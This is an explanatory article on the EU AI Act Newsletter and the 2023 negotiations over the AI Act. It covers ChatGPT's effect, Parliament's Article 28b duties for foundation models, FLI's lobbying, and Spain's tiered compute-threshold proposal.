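# The EU AI Act Newsletter in 2023: ChatGPT, foundation models and the trilogue deal

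## The newsletter, its author and the law it followed

The EU AI Act Newsletter is a free email bulletin about the European Union's law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. Risto Uuk, a policy researcher at the Future of Life Institute (FLI), writes it, and FLI publishes it every two weeks. FLI is a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, and it lobbies on the AI Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Much of the bargaining over its hardest question, what to require of the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, took place in 2023.

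The newsletter probably began in early 2022. The Future of Life Institute's general bulletin for supporters, *FLI January 2022 Newsletter* (2022), described Uuk's work on the Act but did not mention a newsletter about it. On 18 February, Will Jones invited readers of *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) to subscribe to "Risto's EU AI Act newsletter". By May, Jones was recommending it in *FLI April 2022 Newsletter* (2022) to people who missed AI: Decoded, a POLITICO newsletter that Melissa Heikkilä had recently stopped writing.

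Each issue in this period had two regular parts. "Legislative Process" covered what the EU institutions and national governments had done, and "Analyses" covered what other people had written about the law. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022), which covers 29 November to 12 December 2022, is typical. Its first part has two items: a new position from the member states, and a Commission draft asking Europe's standards bodies to write technical standards for the Act. The second part has six. In one, the campaign group Access Now calls for bans on some uses of AI against migrants. In another, the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complains that the draft Act would classify ordinary smartphones as high-risk products. Uuk summarises each argument in a paragraph without judging it, and expresses any opinion mostly through the choice of items.

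The newsletter has largely kept its format. In the podcast edition, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, issue 100 is dated 20 April 2026 and issue 103, dated 1 June, still has a "Legislative Process" section. By 24 November, when Uuk (2026) published *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, that section was headed "Developments", which suits a law that has already passed.

FLI's subscriber counts come from later years, so they don't show how many people read the newsletter in 2023. On FLI's AI Act website, the footer of Taylor Jones's page *Italian* (2024) gives a count of over 36,000 and has a 2025 copyright line. The footer of Uuk's page *The AI Act* (2021) gives over 40,000 and has a 2026 copyright line, though the counts may not date from those years. Two undated biographies, both titled *Risto Uuk*, give higher counts, with over 45,000 on Tech Policy Press and over 50,000 on FLI's staff page.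 FLI's description of the newsletter as "the go-to resource for EU policymakers on the AI Act" is advertising, but the subscriber counts are large for a newsletter about a single regulation.

### Uuk and the Future of Life Institute

FLI began its EU work in 2021 by hiring two people. Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, led advocacy in Brussels and the national capitals, and Uuk did policy research. Uuk had studied philosophy and public policy at the London School of Economics, worked for the World Economic Forum on a project about AI and the economy, and researched trustworthy AI for the Commission. Uuk was a policy researcher at the start of 2023 and EU Research Lead by April 2024, the latter according to Leiden University's *Gianclaudio Malgieri on the AI Act on Luiza's Live Talks* (2024), which also credits Uuk with the AI Act Explorer, an online tool for navigating the law. Uuk is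 now FLI's Head of European Policy and Research.

Uuk's research was closely tied to advocacy. In early 2022 Uuk argued in the news outlet EURACTIV that the Act's ban on manipulative AI was too narrow, because it covered only "subliminal" techniques and most manipulation is not subliminal. FLI now states on its staff page that Uuk "contributed to shaping" the Act's provisions on systemic risk and general-purpose AI (GPAI), meaning AI that can serve many different uses. The newsletter also reported on these provisions. FLI pressed harder on GPAI than on any other subject.

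FLI lobbies openly. It is listed in the EU Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy, and gives its registration number on the AI Act website (Future of Life Institute, *About us*). It published a position paper on the Act in August 2021. In March 2022 its president, Max Tegmark, told a parliamentary hearing by video link that general-purpose systems should have to meet the Act's article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The draft at the time suggested exempting them altogether, as Jones (2022) reported in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*. When the French government, then chairing the member states' talks, moved to include such systems, FLI welcomed a change it had "advocated for" since the first draft. *FLI May 2022 Newsletter* (Future of Life Institute, 2022) adds that FLI had just held a workshop on the subject for parliamentary assistants,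 at which Uuk gave a presentation. Later that year FLI proposed its own definition of general-purpose AI for the Act.

FLI described its aims slightly differently to different audiences. On the AI Act website, its first European priority is to "promote the beneficial development of artificial intelligence". In January 2022, Brakel and Uuk held a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good. There, the first priority was to "mitigate the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence". The second priority, rules for lethal autonomous weapons, was the same in both places. Uuk also told the forum that FLI had engaged with countries including Sweden, Estonia, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, and that Czechia and Sweden mattered because they would chair the Council next. Uuk's forum profile shows that session,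 older posts and comments, but no issue of the newsletter.

The welcome line of every issue cited here names the Future of Life Institute (FLI) as the publisher, and Uuk's July 2023 summary of FLI's negotiating position included the words "where I work" beside the institute's name. The welcome line does not mention lobbying, however, and issue 19 did not tell readers that FLI had spent more than a year campaigning on one of the provisions in its lead item.

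### A law built on intended purpose

The Act began as product regulation. The Commission built its proposal on four levels of risk, which the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University describes (CSET, 2023). An AI system's level determines what its provider, meaning whoever develops it and puts it on the market, has to do.

| Level of risk | What falls in it | Consequence |
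|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable groups, social scoring by public authorities, live biometric identification by police in public places (with exceptions) | Ban |
| High | Safety components of regulated products such as medical devices; sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education, border control and policing | Strict duties before and after sale |
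| Limited | Chatbots, AI-generated or manipulated content | Duty to tell people |
| Minimal | Everything else | No new duties |

Software for ranking job applicants, for example, is a high-risk system because its intended purpose, recruitment, is on the list of sensitive uses. The company that sells it must manage the risks, check the quality of its data, write technical documentation, provide for record-keeping and human oversight, and meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must also enter the system in an EU database and, after the sale, report serious incidents to the authorities. In most cases the company assesses its own compliance. The heaviest fines, up to €30 million or 6% of annual turnover, were for breaking the bans, according to an overview by the firm Holistic AI that Uuk summarised in issue 19.

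The obligations in the 2021 proposal depended on what a system was for, but a large language model has no single purpose. One customer may use it for a travel website's chatbot and another to rank job applicants, and its developer need not have declared either use at release. The developer could therefore have no obligations under the proposal, while a firm that turned the model into a recruitment tool would become the provider of a high-risk system and have to meet all of them, including giving assurances about training data it had never seen.

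CSET judged that the use-based approach "fails" for such models, and noted that the Commission's draft had no relevant provisions because the models had emerged only recently. Speakers at a Mozilla event, which Uuk also summarised in issue 19, had reached much the same view. They said that a law modelled on product safety does not account for the many ways people can use or misuse one system, and they wanted duties to fall on the companies best able to comply.

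There is a respectable case for the original design, because harm happens when a model is used. In the forum session, Uuk quoted a relevant sentence from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper on large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. The paper says that one can measure a bias directly in the model, "though the harm itself is only realized when the foundation model is adapted". Both camps can use that sentence, because the application is the obvious thing to regulate if the harm arises only there, but the developer is the obvious party to look for a fault that is detectable in the model. Much of the argument of 2023 was about which half of the sentence should count for more.

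### How far the bill had got by January 2023

An EU law of this kind starts with a proposal from the Commission. The European Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council of the EU, where ministers from the 27 national governments sit, then amend it separately. Once each has a position, their negotiators meet the Commission in closed talks known as trilogues to agree on a single text, which both bodies must then formally approve. For a law like the AI Act, approval in the Council takes at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so a few large countries have considerable influence.

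In the Council, the government holding the presidency, which rotates every six months, drafts compromise texts. National officials examine them in detail in a working party, and the presidency then revises them. Slovenia began this process in the second half of 2021 by editing the classification of high-risk systems, as Inside Global Tech's *EMEA AI Legislative and Regulatory Roundup 2021 and Forecast 2022* (2022) recounts. France took over in January 2022 and, according to a progress report by the Council of the EU, brought partial drafts to nine meetings of the telecoms working party between 18 January and 17 May, with a further meeting for justice and home affairs experts.

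The French text of spring 2022 placed duties directly on the builders of general-purpose AI systems, requiring them to show appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain a risk management system. Czechia, which followed France, kept general-purpose systems within the law but removed the direct duties. Open Future's *New Czech presidency compromise proposal* (2022) explains that the Commission would instead later adopt implementing acts, detailed binding rules that it issues under a power in the law, to specify how the requirements should apply.

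The Council kept that solution in its final position, or "general approach", of 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) explains that certain high-risk requirements would extend to general-purpose systems that become part of a high-risk system, but only through an implementing act. That act would follow a consultation and a detailed impact assessment that took account of technical feasibility and the state of the market. The governments thus accepted that the makers of general-purpose AI should have obligations, but put off deciding what those were. The delay can be defended as prudent because the technology was changing quickly, but it meant that developers could not tell from the text what they would have to do. For FLI, the provision was a step back from the French draft. Uuk gave it one neutral sentence in issue 19.

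The Council was more definite in other parts of the general approach. It narrowed the definition of AI to systems that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based methods, to leave out simpler software. It extended the ban on social scoring to private companies and excluded military, defence and national security uses from the law. It also added a filter to the high-risk category to exempt systems unlikely to cause serious harm to fundamental rights or pose other significant risks.

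Parliament was further behind. It had given the bill jointly to two committees, one for the internal market and consumer protection and one for civil liberties. Each supplied a rapporteur, the member who steers a bill through. The Council of the EU's progress report lists them as Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group. The legal affairs, industry and culture committees also had a part. The rapporteurs had to find a majority with the "shadow rapporteurs", who negotiate for the other political groups, and had not found one by the start of 2023. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported on 30 January that the negotiators "finally need to agree on important points" if they wanted to open talks with the Council before the end of the year.

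When Sweden took over the presidency on 1 January 2023, the bill had a Council position but no Parliament position and no date for a trilogue. The 2024 parliamentary election set an informal deadline, and the law firm Taylor Wessing, in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act*, expected the institutions to aim for a conclusion by autumn 2023 at the latest. The Council had settled its approach to general-purpose AI just as the subject was about to become much harder to postpone. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November, six days before ministers adopted their text. Issue 19 covers the two weeks in which both events happened but does not mention the release.

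## January to June 2023: ChatGPT and Parliament's rules for foundation models

The Council had settled its position before it could react to ChatGPT, but Parliament was still writing its own. It spent much of the first half of 2023 deciding what to do about large models. The Commission's proposal gave it little to start from. The Japan Times (2023) pointed out that the 108-page text used the word "chatbot" once. Its references to AI-generated content were mostly about deepfakes, meaning images or audio that imitate real people. The think tank Bruegel conceded in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023) that the proposal might have seemed right for the technology of April 2021.

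National governments were already debating how to treat systems like ChatGPT before its release, as the regulatory news service MLex noted in *EU will struggle to keep AI rules up to date* and the French and Czech drafts of 2022 confirm. POLITICO's claim that ChatGPT "broke the EU plan to regulate AI" therefore exaggerates its part. The more important change was political, because millions of people were now using a general-purpose system and it was harder to leave the subject for later.

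### The plan to list AI-written text as high-risk

The rapporteurs, Benifei and Tudorache, first tried to fit ChatGPT into the bill's existing structure. In February they reportedly proposed expanding the list of high-risk uses to include deepfakes of people saying or doing things that never happened and AI-generated text that people could mistake for human writing. A chatbot that drafts letters could then have been in the same category as software that ranks job applicants. The plan had the advantage of using duties already in the bill.

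The proposal's weakness was that how human a text looks has little to do with how dangerous it is. A birthday message and a fabricated news report can both pass for human writing. Helberger and Diakopoulos (2023), in *ChatGPT and the AI Act*, saw a broader problem. Generative AI has no intended purpose, and people were adopting it on a very large scale. They doubted that anyone could sort such systems into high-risk and other categories, or predict their future risks. They also worried about "private risk ordering", roughly, companies deciding for themselves, through contracts and terms of use, who is responsible for what.

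Stuart Russell, a British-American computer scientist, raised a different concern at a European Parliament event on 7 March. He called it "a bad idea to keep adapting legislation to the latest fad", because the law would be out of date immediately. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, was also unenthusiastic when questioned, and MLex put that part of its report under the heading "Already dealt with". Russell's warning is a good argument against the February plan, since a rule about human-looking text covers only one kind of product. It is a weaker argument against a rule for models with many uses, which would also cover models that nobody had yet built.

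The rapporteurs moved in that direction on 14 March, when they presented a draft on general-purpose AI. The Council had defined these systems as ones "intended by the provider to perform generally applicable functions", such as recognising images or speech, in many contexts. According to Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023), critics found this definition too vague and thought the duties carried too much legal liability for open-source projects, which publish their work for others to use and modify. The rapporteurs instead based their definition on how a system is trained. This is harder to evade, because a provider can more easily claim a narrow intention than misrepresent how it built the system.

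### The pause letter and Parliament's reply

FLI published its open letter eight days later, on 22 March, according to its anniversary bulletin, *A pause didn't happen. So what did?* The letter called on AI labs to stop developing systems more powerful than OpenAI's newest model, GPT-4, for six months. By mid-April, over 26,000 people had signed it, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and researchers at Google's AI lab DeepMind, according to TNW's *EU lawmakers fear AI moving too fast, call for global oversight*.

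Table.Media's *Parliament to add general-purpose AI to AI Act* (2023) reported on 13 April that Parliament's negotiators rejected a moratorium. A few days later, twelve of the members working on the bill answered FLI with their own open letter, *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament* (2023). They shared some of FLI's concerns and disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", but accepted what they took to be its core message, that powerful AI needed significant political attention.

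The twelve members described the AI Act as a tool for specific high-risk uses and wrote that it also needed preliminary rules for powerful general-purpose systems. They committed to providing, within the Act, "a set of rules specifically tailored to foundation models", the large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. They also asked Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and US President Joe Biden to convene a global summit on AI, invited other countries, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint, and called on AI companies to keep control of what they were building.

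Both rapporteurs signed, as did eight shadow rapporteurs and the members responsible for the opinions of the industry and culture committees. They came from five political groups, from the Greens to the conservative ECR. The signatories would negotiate Parliament's text, so their promise was a strong sign of what it would contain.

Tegmark, FLI's president, was "delighted" with the reply. He responded to the charge of alarmism by telling Reuters, in a report carried by The Jerusalem Post, that the members could hold any opinion "as long as they do the right thing". He added that a key goal of the letter had been to bring discussion of policymaking and regulation into the mainstream.

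By that standard FLI had some success, but it can take only limited credit, because the rapporteurs had presented their draft on general-purpose AI before the letter appeared and governments had been arguing about the subject for a year. The twelve members also said they were rethinking their work because the public now had access to powerful AI, whose performance had improved exponentially within a year. The letter probably made it easier for them to agree in public on something they were already considering.

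Others besides FLI pressed for duties on developers. In April, researchers including Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute published a policy brief with 57 further signatories. They wanted Europe to regulate general-purpose AI throughout its life cycle and not to exempt the original developers, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*.

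The committees had planned to vote on 26 April, but they postponed after new systems such as ChatGPT led members to reconsider the text, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*. The political groups reached a deal on 27 April. It included open-source foundation models, according to Access Partnership's *AI Policy Lab Newsletter April 2023* (2023).

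### What Article 28b required

The two lead committees adopted the result on 11 May. The new rules for foundation models were in Article 28b, which Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* (2023) sets out. The text defined a foundation model as an AI model "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". This definition covered models, the trained components, whereas the March definition had covered systems, the products built around them. The duties therefore began earlier in the supply chain. Members justified this by the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*.

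The provider had seven duties. Mayer Brown (2023) and Chambers' *The latest version of the Artificial Intelligence Act* give details on quality management and energy use.

| Duty | What the provider had to do | Place in Article 28b |
|---|---|---|
| Risk mitigation | Show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, before and throughout development | 2(a) |
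| Data governance | Use only datasets under suitable governance, and examine the sources for suitability and bias | 2(b) |
| Performance and safety | Reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity | 2(c) |
| Energy use | Apply relevant standards to cut energy and resource use and make the system more efficient | 2(d) |
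| Documentation | Write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions for companies that build on the model | 2(e) |
| Quality management | Set up a system to ensure and document compliance | 2(f) |
| Registration | Enter the model in an EU database before releasing it or putting it into use in the EU | 2(g) |

The documentation duty addressed a gap in the Commission's proposal. If a firm built a recruitment tool on a language model, the model's developer would now have to supply information to help the firm comply. The duty on risk was much more ambitious. Engineers can test a medical device for electrical faults, but it is far less clear how they could show that a language model poses no avoidable risk to democracy. Terms such as "appropriate" and "reasonably foreseeable" also left much for standards bodies and regulators to settle.

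Providers of foundation models used for generative AI had further obligations. The text defined generative AI as systems specifically intended to generate content such as complex text, images, audio or video, with varying levels of autonomy. According to an account of the April deal on the website Rocking Robots, providers had to design and develop the models in line with EU law and fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. They also had to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their use of copyrighted training data.

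That last requirement is harder to meet than it looks, because copyright normally arises without registration. A company that has trained a model on billions of web pages therefore has no master list of protected works. If "sufficiently detailed" meant naming the main collections of data, a provider could comply quickly, but an author could not find out whether a particular book had been used. If it meant identifying individual works, the author could find out, but compliance might be impossible.

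The Council had left the requirements for general-purpose AI to a later implementing act and tied them to high-risk uses. Parliament instead wrote them into the law, and providers would have to meet them however customers used the model. This gave developers more notice of their obligations, but it committed legislators to a list of duties for a technology that had surprised them only months before. The definition of a foundation model contained no numerical threshold, so companies had to judge whether their data were "broad" enough or their training "at scale".

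The committees were more accommodating towards ordinary high-risk systems. A system intended for one of the listed sensitive uses would count as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have to notify the regulator, and could be penalised if it put the system into use and turned out to be wrong.

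### Two votes and a ban on facial recognition

The committees approved the text by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions (Wodecki, 2023, *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models*). In FLI's general bulletin of 31 May, *Progress on the EU AI Act!*, Jones (2023) wrote that the institute was "delighted" to see general-purpose systems in the draft, in line with its 2021 position paper and more recent recommendations. Jones argued for the rules by citing disinformation, non-consensual pornography and privacy violations, with GPT-4 and the image generator Stable Diffusion as examples. The same issue reported that leading scientists had compared the danger of extinction from AI to nuclear war, but Jones did not use this to argue for the Act.

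The full Parliament voted on 14 June. The result was 499 in favour and 28 against, with 93 abstentions.

Live facial recognition was more contentious. The Commission had proposed banning police from using it in public places, with exceptions. Parliament's text was stricter, and some members tried to loosen the ban before the final vote. The attempt failed, and the plenary made no changes to the committees' version, as Table.Media reported. Supporters of exceptions usually argue that police may need the technology to find a missing child or prevent an attack. Opponents usually reply that police can use an exception at short notice only if cameras, software and a database of faces are already in place, so even a narrow exception can lead to permanent surveillance equipment.

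In April, Parliament's negotiators dropped the idea of banning AI tools for the general monitoring of private communications after the centre-right European People's Party objected, according to Rocking Robots.

Ursula Pachl of the European Consumer Organisation, quoted in Fortune's *Europe's A.I. Act enters the final stretch* (2023), called the bans on facial recognition in public spaces and on social scoring by businesses essential. But she regretted that companies could decide whether their own systems were high-risk and so escape the main rules. Trade unionists also disliked the "significant risk" test and would have preferred a precautionary approach to AI at work.

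### Who could bear the duties

In the first practical test of Parliament's text, Kevin Klyman, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford University assessed how far ten providers of foundation models already met its requirements. Klyman and Bommasani discussed the preliminary findings on Euractiv's *The Tech Brief*. Artisana's *AI Brief* (2023) reported on 26 June that leading language models fell short. No provider was breaking the law, since the text was only a negotiating position. Critics could conclude from the result that the duties were unrealistic, while supporters could conclude that companies would not meet them until the law obliged them to.

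The most serious complaint was that an article making the same basic demands of every provider would cost a start-up far more, relative to its income, than it would cost Google. A group that gives its model away may have no income to pay for documentation, testing and a quality management system. In its position for the trilogues, the German AI Association warned of disproportionate costs for Europe's AI companies. It wanted to limit the requirements for foundation models to transparency and data governance, in proportion to the risk of each specific use. Executives from 150 businesses made a similar complaint about cost in a letter that summer.

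In July, Uuk summarised the association's position beside that of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in the institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #33*. In reply to this kind of objection, FLI argued that Parliament had rightly given most of the responsibility to the builders of general-purpose AI, because they have the resources and knowledge to comply. The companies that adapt a model, who would otherwise have to do the work, are often small themselves and know less about the model than its builder does. FLI wanted to add checks on who the builders' customers were and assessments by independent third parties to the builders' duties. It also wanted to stop large companies from escaping responsibility by declaring that nobody should use their systems for high-risk purposes.

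FLI's answer is convincing for a company such as OpenAI, which has money and knows its models in detail. It is weaker for a university group or a few volunteers, who may know their model very well but be unable to pay for an outside assessment. The German association's alternative also has a weakness, because developers often don't know a model's specific uses when they release it. Making the rules proportionate to use would bring back the problem that Article 28b was supposed to solve.

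The law's definitions would also help determine which models it covered. FLI recommended that the definition of general-purpose AI expressly include foundation models and generative systems, which Parliament's text treated under separate terms. In June, Uuk published a paper with Gutierrez and Tamkin on how to define general-purpose AI.

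## July to October 2023: the trilogues begin

Spain took over the Council presidency on 1 July 2023, about two weeks after Parliament's vote, and negotiated for the 27 governments until the end of the year. Issue 33 of the newsletter came out in July, before the trilogue on the 18th. Three of its seven items cover the negotiations, and the rest cover the demands or activities of FLI, a trade association, a group of executives and Google.

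### What issue 33 reported

Uuk began with a Spanish document that listed options for the most disputed parts of the bill. Governments could keep the Council's definition of AI, adopt Parliament's or wait for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that was reviewing its own. For high-risk systems, they could accept Parliament's "significant risk" test without the duty to notify a regulator, or give providers binding criteria for assessing themselves. Spain also asked whether the Act was the right place for concepts such as democracy and sustainability.

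The next item covered regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can try out AI applications under an authority's supervision. Parliament wanted every country to set one up, but the Council's text left the choice to governments, and eight of them supported that. Parliament also wanted the law to presume that a system leaving a sandbox complied with the rules. Spain worried about losing control over compliance and about the effect on competition. Uuk then reported that Belgium, which would hold the presidency from January 2024, wanted an EU body with the expertise to analyse algorithms. Belgium suggested upgrading the Commission's European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency in Seville instead of founding a new agency.

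The "Analyses" part covered the trilogue positions of FLI and the German AI Association. Besides lighter duties for foundation models, the association wanted a narrower definition of AI, a shorter list of high-risk uses that took company size into account, timely technical standards and more support for start-ups. In the last item, the head of Google's cloud division told CNBC that the company was in talks with EU regulators and working on ways to distinguish AI-generated content from human work, including a watermark for images.

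The letter from 150 businesses came between these. Fortune (2023) reported on 30 June that its signatories included Meta's chief AI scientist and the heads of Renault and Siemens. The *Open letter to the representatives of the European Commission* warned that Parliament's rules would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. The signatories wanted the law to state only broad principles and an expert body to work out and update the details. They accepted that developers should have a duty of care, label AI-generated content and test new models for safety before release.

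Tudorache replied that the signatories had not read the text properly and, according to Techzine, blamed "the aggressive lobby of a few". Their main complaint did reflect the text, since Article 28b applied to foundation models regardless of their use. But the article also required much of the testing they said they accepted. The main disagreement was whether to put such duties in the law or leave them to a more flexible body.

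### How fairly it treated FLI's opponents

There are good reasons to call the issue biased. FLI's analysis came first of the four. Uuk disclosed that he worked at FLI but not that he had co-written its position paper with Mark Brakel, so readers could not tell that he was summarising his own work. The wording also slightly favours FLI, which "emphasises" that Parliament "rightly" put most responsibility on builders, while the German association is said to "argue". Only the item on the executives' letter ends with a rebuttal, which complains about lobbyists, although the newsletter's publisher is itself a lobbying organisation.

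Uuk's summary also made the executives look more hostile to regulation than they were. It left out the requirements they accepted, and it described their proposed body as one of "industry experts", although the letter asked for "experts at EU level". The mistake about the experts may have come from the press, since Uuk relied on a Financial Times report, and Information Age's *EU AI Act met with claims of stifled innovation* described the body in much the same way.

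However, Uuk gave the German association about 150 words, as many as FLI got, and set out its demands without comment. Together, the three items on industry are more than twice as long as the one on FLI. Uuk relied on Luca Bertuzzi of EURACTIV and Pieter Haeck of POLITICO for news of the negotiations, credited both, and kept FLI's views out of those items. But the industry voices overlapped, because the German association's chief executive and chairman had both signed the executives' letter. No consumer group, trade union or digital-rights organisation appears in the issue.

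A rival newsletter from the same month, *CDT Europe's AI Bulletin* (Ceraulo and Reis, 2023), was more openly opinionated. Written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, it criticised both definitions of AI in the middle of its news report. It also discussed at length the fundamental rights impact assessments that Parliament wanted organisations to carry out before using a high-risk system, which Uuk mentioned only in a list. Each newsletter gave most space to its publisher's concerns, but issue 33 kept news and advocacy further apart. It treated opponents mostly fairly, though its disclosure about FLI's own paper was incomplete.

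### What FLI wanted from the negotiators

In *FLI Position Paper*, Brakel and Uuk (2023) wanted the duties in Parliament's Article 28b to cover all general-purpose AI and to be in the law itself, not in a later implementing act as the Council preferred. Builders would also have to design their systems to log events automatically, and companies using the systems would report risks to the builders. Those companies would keep the duties that depend on a particular use, such as human oversight.

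The paper's case against a separate category for foundation models is partly convincing. Brakel and Uuk feared that a developer might escape the heavier duties by temporarily stopping other firms from building on its model, but Parliament's definition depended on whether a model was adaptable, not on whether its developer let anyone adapt it. Their objection to the words "broad data at scale" was stronger, because that wording could exclude a capable model that had learned mainly in simulated environments.

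Their proposal for "know your customer" checks borrowed from banking. A provider would ask each business customer how it planned to use and modify the model, and would then check regularly that this was still true. If the provider found a risk, it would have to ask the customer to change course, or restrict or withdraw the customer's access. Brakel and Uuk expected the burden on large providers to be small, because the checks would probably apply to a select number of customers. The checks could work for a company that sells access over the internet, but not in the same way for open-source models, which FLI's definition expressly included, because a developer cannot withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

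FLI also wanted general-purpose AI to be assessed by outsiders before release. Under the Council's text, providers would check their own compliance. FLI wanted a notified body, an organisation that a government authorises to assess products, to examine providers' quality management and documentation. Accredited auditors would test for dangerous capabilities, possible use in weapons and risks to society, and a provider could not release a system without their certificate, which would have been close to a licensing system. Brakel and Uuk conceded that developers might not fully understand the harms their models could cause. That is a reason to want an outside check, but it also makes it harder to decide what a model must do to pass.

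FLI's demand to delete Article 4c of the Council's text was the one most directly opposed to industry's. The article exempted a provider that had excluded all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had sufficient reason to expect misuse. FLI wanted it deleted because a large company could use one sentence to pass its obligations to smaller customers. On 29 September, around fifteen industry associations asked that developers be able to prohibit high-risk uses or limit their liability for what others did, according to Agence Europe's *Around fifteen associations call on EU not to impose overly stringent requirements* (2023).

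FLI also supported Parliament's proposal for an AI Office and wanted it to be an independent EU agency. Developers would have to tell the office about their plans to release systems still in development, and the office would arrange for vetted researchers to access advanced models.

### The rounds of June, July and early October

Negotiators had held the first trilogue on 14 June, immediately after Parliament's vote and while Sweden still chaired the Council. It was largely a formality. The three institutions presented their priorities and told their officials to start work on the whole text, according to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a note Spain sent to the governments' ambassadors on 17 October.

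At the 18 July round, negotiators reached the first agreements, on some of the less controversial parts and most of the chapter on supporting innovation, which includes sandboxes. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), the subjects agreed by July included the duties of providers and users of high-risk systems, the bodies that assess compliance, and technical standards. The Council of the EU recorded that officials then held ten technical meetings before the next round.

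Accounts of the Strasbourg round on 2 and 3 October differ. According to Osborne Clarke's *Artificial intelligence* (2023), one of the rapporteurs said that negotiators had agreed on sandboxes, enforcement, fines and the architecture for classifying high-risk systems. In its note, Spain called the talks on classification, the list of high-risk uses and the scope of the law inconclusive. Both accounts could be true if negotiators had agreed on an outline but not on the wording. Spain put classification back on the agenda for 24 October, so negotiators clearly hadn't finished with it.

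In Strasbourg, the Commission also proposed good practices for foundation models, such as documentation and testing, with a second tier of further obligations, such as outside audits, as described in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Two weeks later, Spain had turned this idea into a detailed plan.

### Spain's tiered proposal

Spain's note was a basis for discussion and contained no draft articles on foundation models. It divided the duties into three groups. Several of the duties involved red-teaming, which means trying to make a model misbehave to find its weaknesses.

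| What the rules would cover | How to identify it | What the provider would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| All foundation models | Able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently | Document the model, its training and internal red-teaming; evaluate it with standard tests; give information to companies that build on it and let them test it |
| "Very capable" foundation models | Training compute above a threshold | All of the above, plus red-teaming by outside testers, a system for assessing and reducing risks, and regular checks by independent auditors |
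| General-purpose AI systems used at scale | Provisionally, 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users | Red-teaming by outside testers and a system for assessing and reducing risks |

This was much lighter than Parliament's text for most developers. A university group with a modest model would have to document and test it, but would not have to show that it had reduced risks to democracy or the environment. The heavier duties would fall on providers whose models were unusually powerful or whose products had very many users. The provider of a very popular chatbot could therefore face extra duties even if the model inside it was ordinary.

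Spain described very capable models as ones whose capabilities "go beyond the current state-of-the-art" and which people may not yet fully understand. Since nobody could measure this reliably, it proposed using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, as a proxy. A provider whose model reached the threshold would have to notify the AI Office, but could try to show that the model did not belong in this category. The Office could also add a model below the threshold, for example after a warning from scientists. Spain gave no figure for the threshold, but suggested setting it at the compute expected for the best models of 2024 and 2025, which might have left out every model on the market in October 2023.

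FLI would have got some of what it wanted. The plan included outside testing and an AI Office that could investigate providers and, as a last resort, suspend a model. But very capable models would not need a certificate before release, and the Office would sit inside the Commission, with the Seville centre as an example of how this could work. Spain chose a middle course on high-risk uses, under which providers could still exclude them but would then have to take measures to detect and prevent them. Spain also kept Parliament's "sufficiently detailed" summary of training content and left the Office to provide a template, which would settle how much detail was enough.

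In the same note, Spain looked for a compromise on live facial recognition. Police could use it to search for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to pursue suspects in 16 types of serious crime, half as many as in the Commission's proposal. One proposed safeguard was to require a court's permission. In return, Parliament would have to accept exceptions to its complete ban and give up or narrow some of its other bans.

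### The objections of 24 October

On the day of the fourth trilogue, the European AI Forum, an association representing European AI companies, published the statement *Regulation of Foundation Models/General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023) with three firms, Aleph Alpha, Lengoo and Nyonic. The statement objected mainly to the compute threshold, though it did not reject tiers in principle. The signatories argued that the number of operations has no effect on a model's risk and shows only that the model is large, that legislators would have to keep updating the figure, and that companies could easily get round it. They also found the basic duties vague and feared higher costs and slower releases.

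They were right that compute is an imperfect measure. Spain acknowledged in its own note that the research behind it was very recent and covered only language models, and that models were becoming more efficient. But they went too far in claiming that compute is no guide to capability, because developers had been getting more capable models by training them with more compute. The statement also defined the unit as operations per second, which measures a computer's speed, while Spain was counting the total operations used in training. The Office's power to designate models below the threshold would have made evasion harder.

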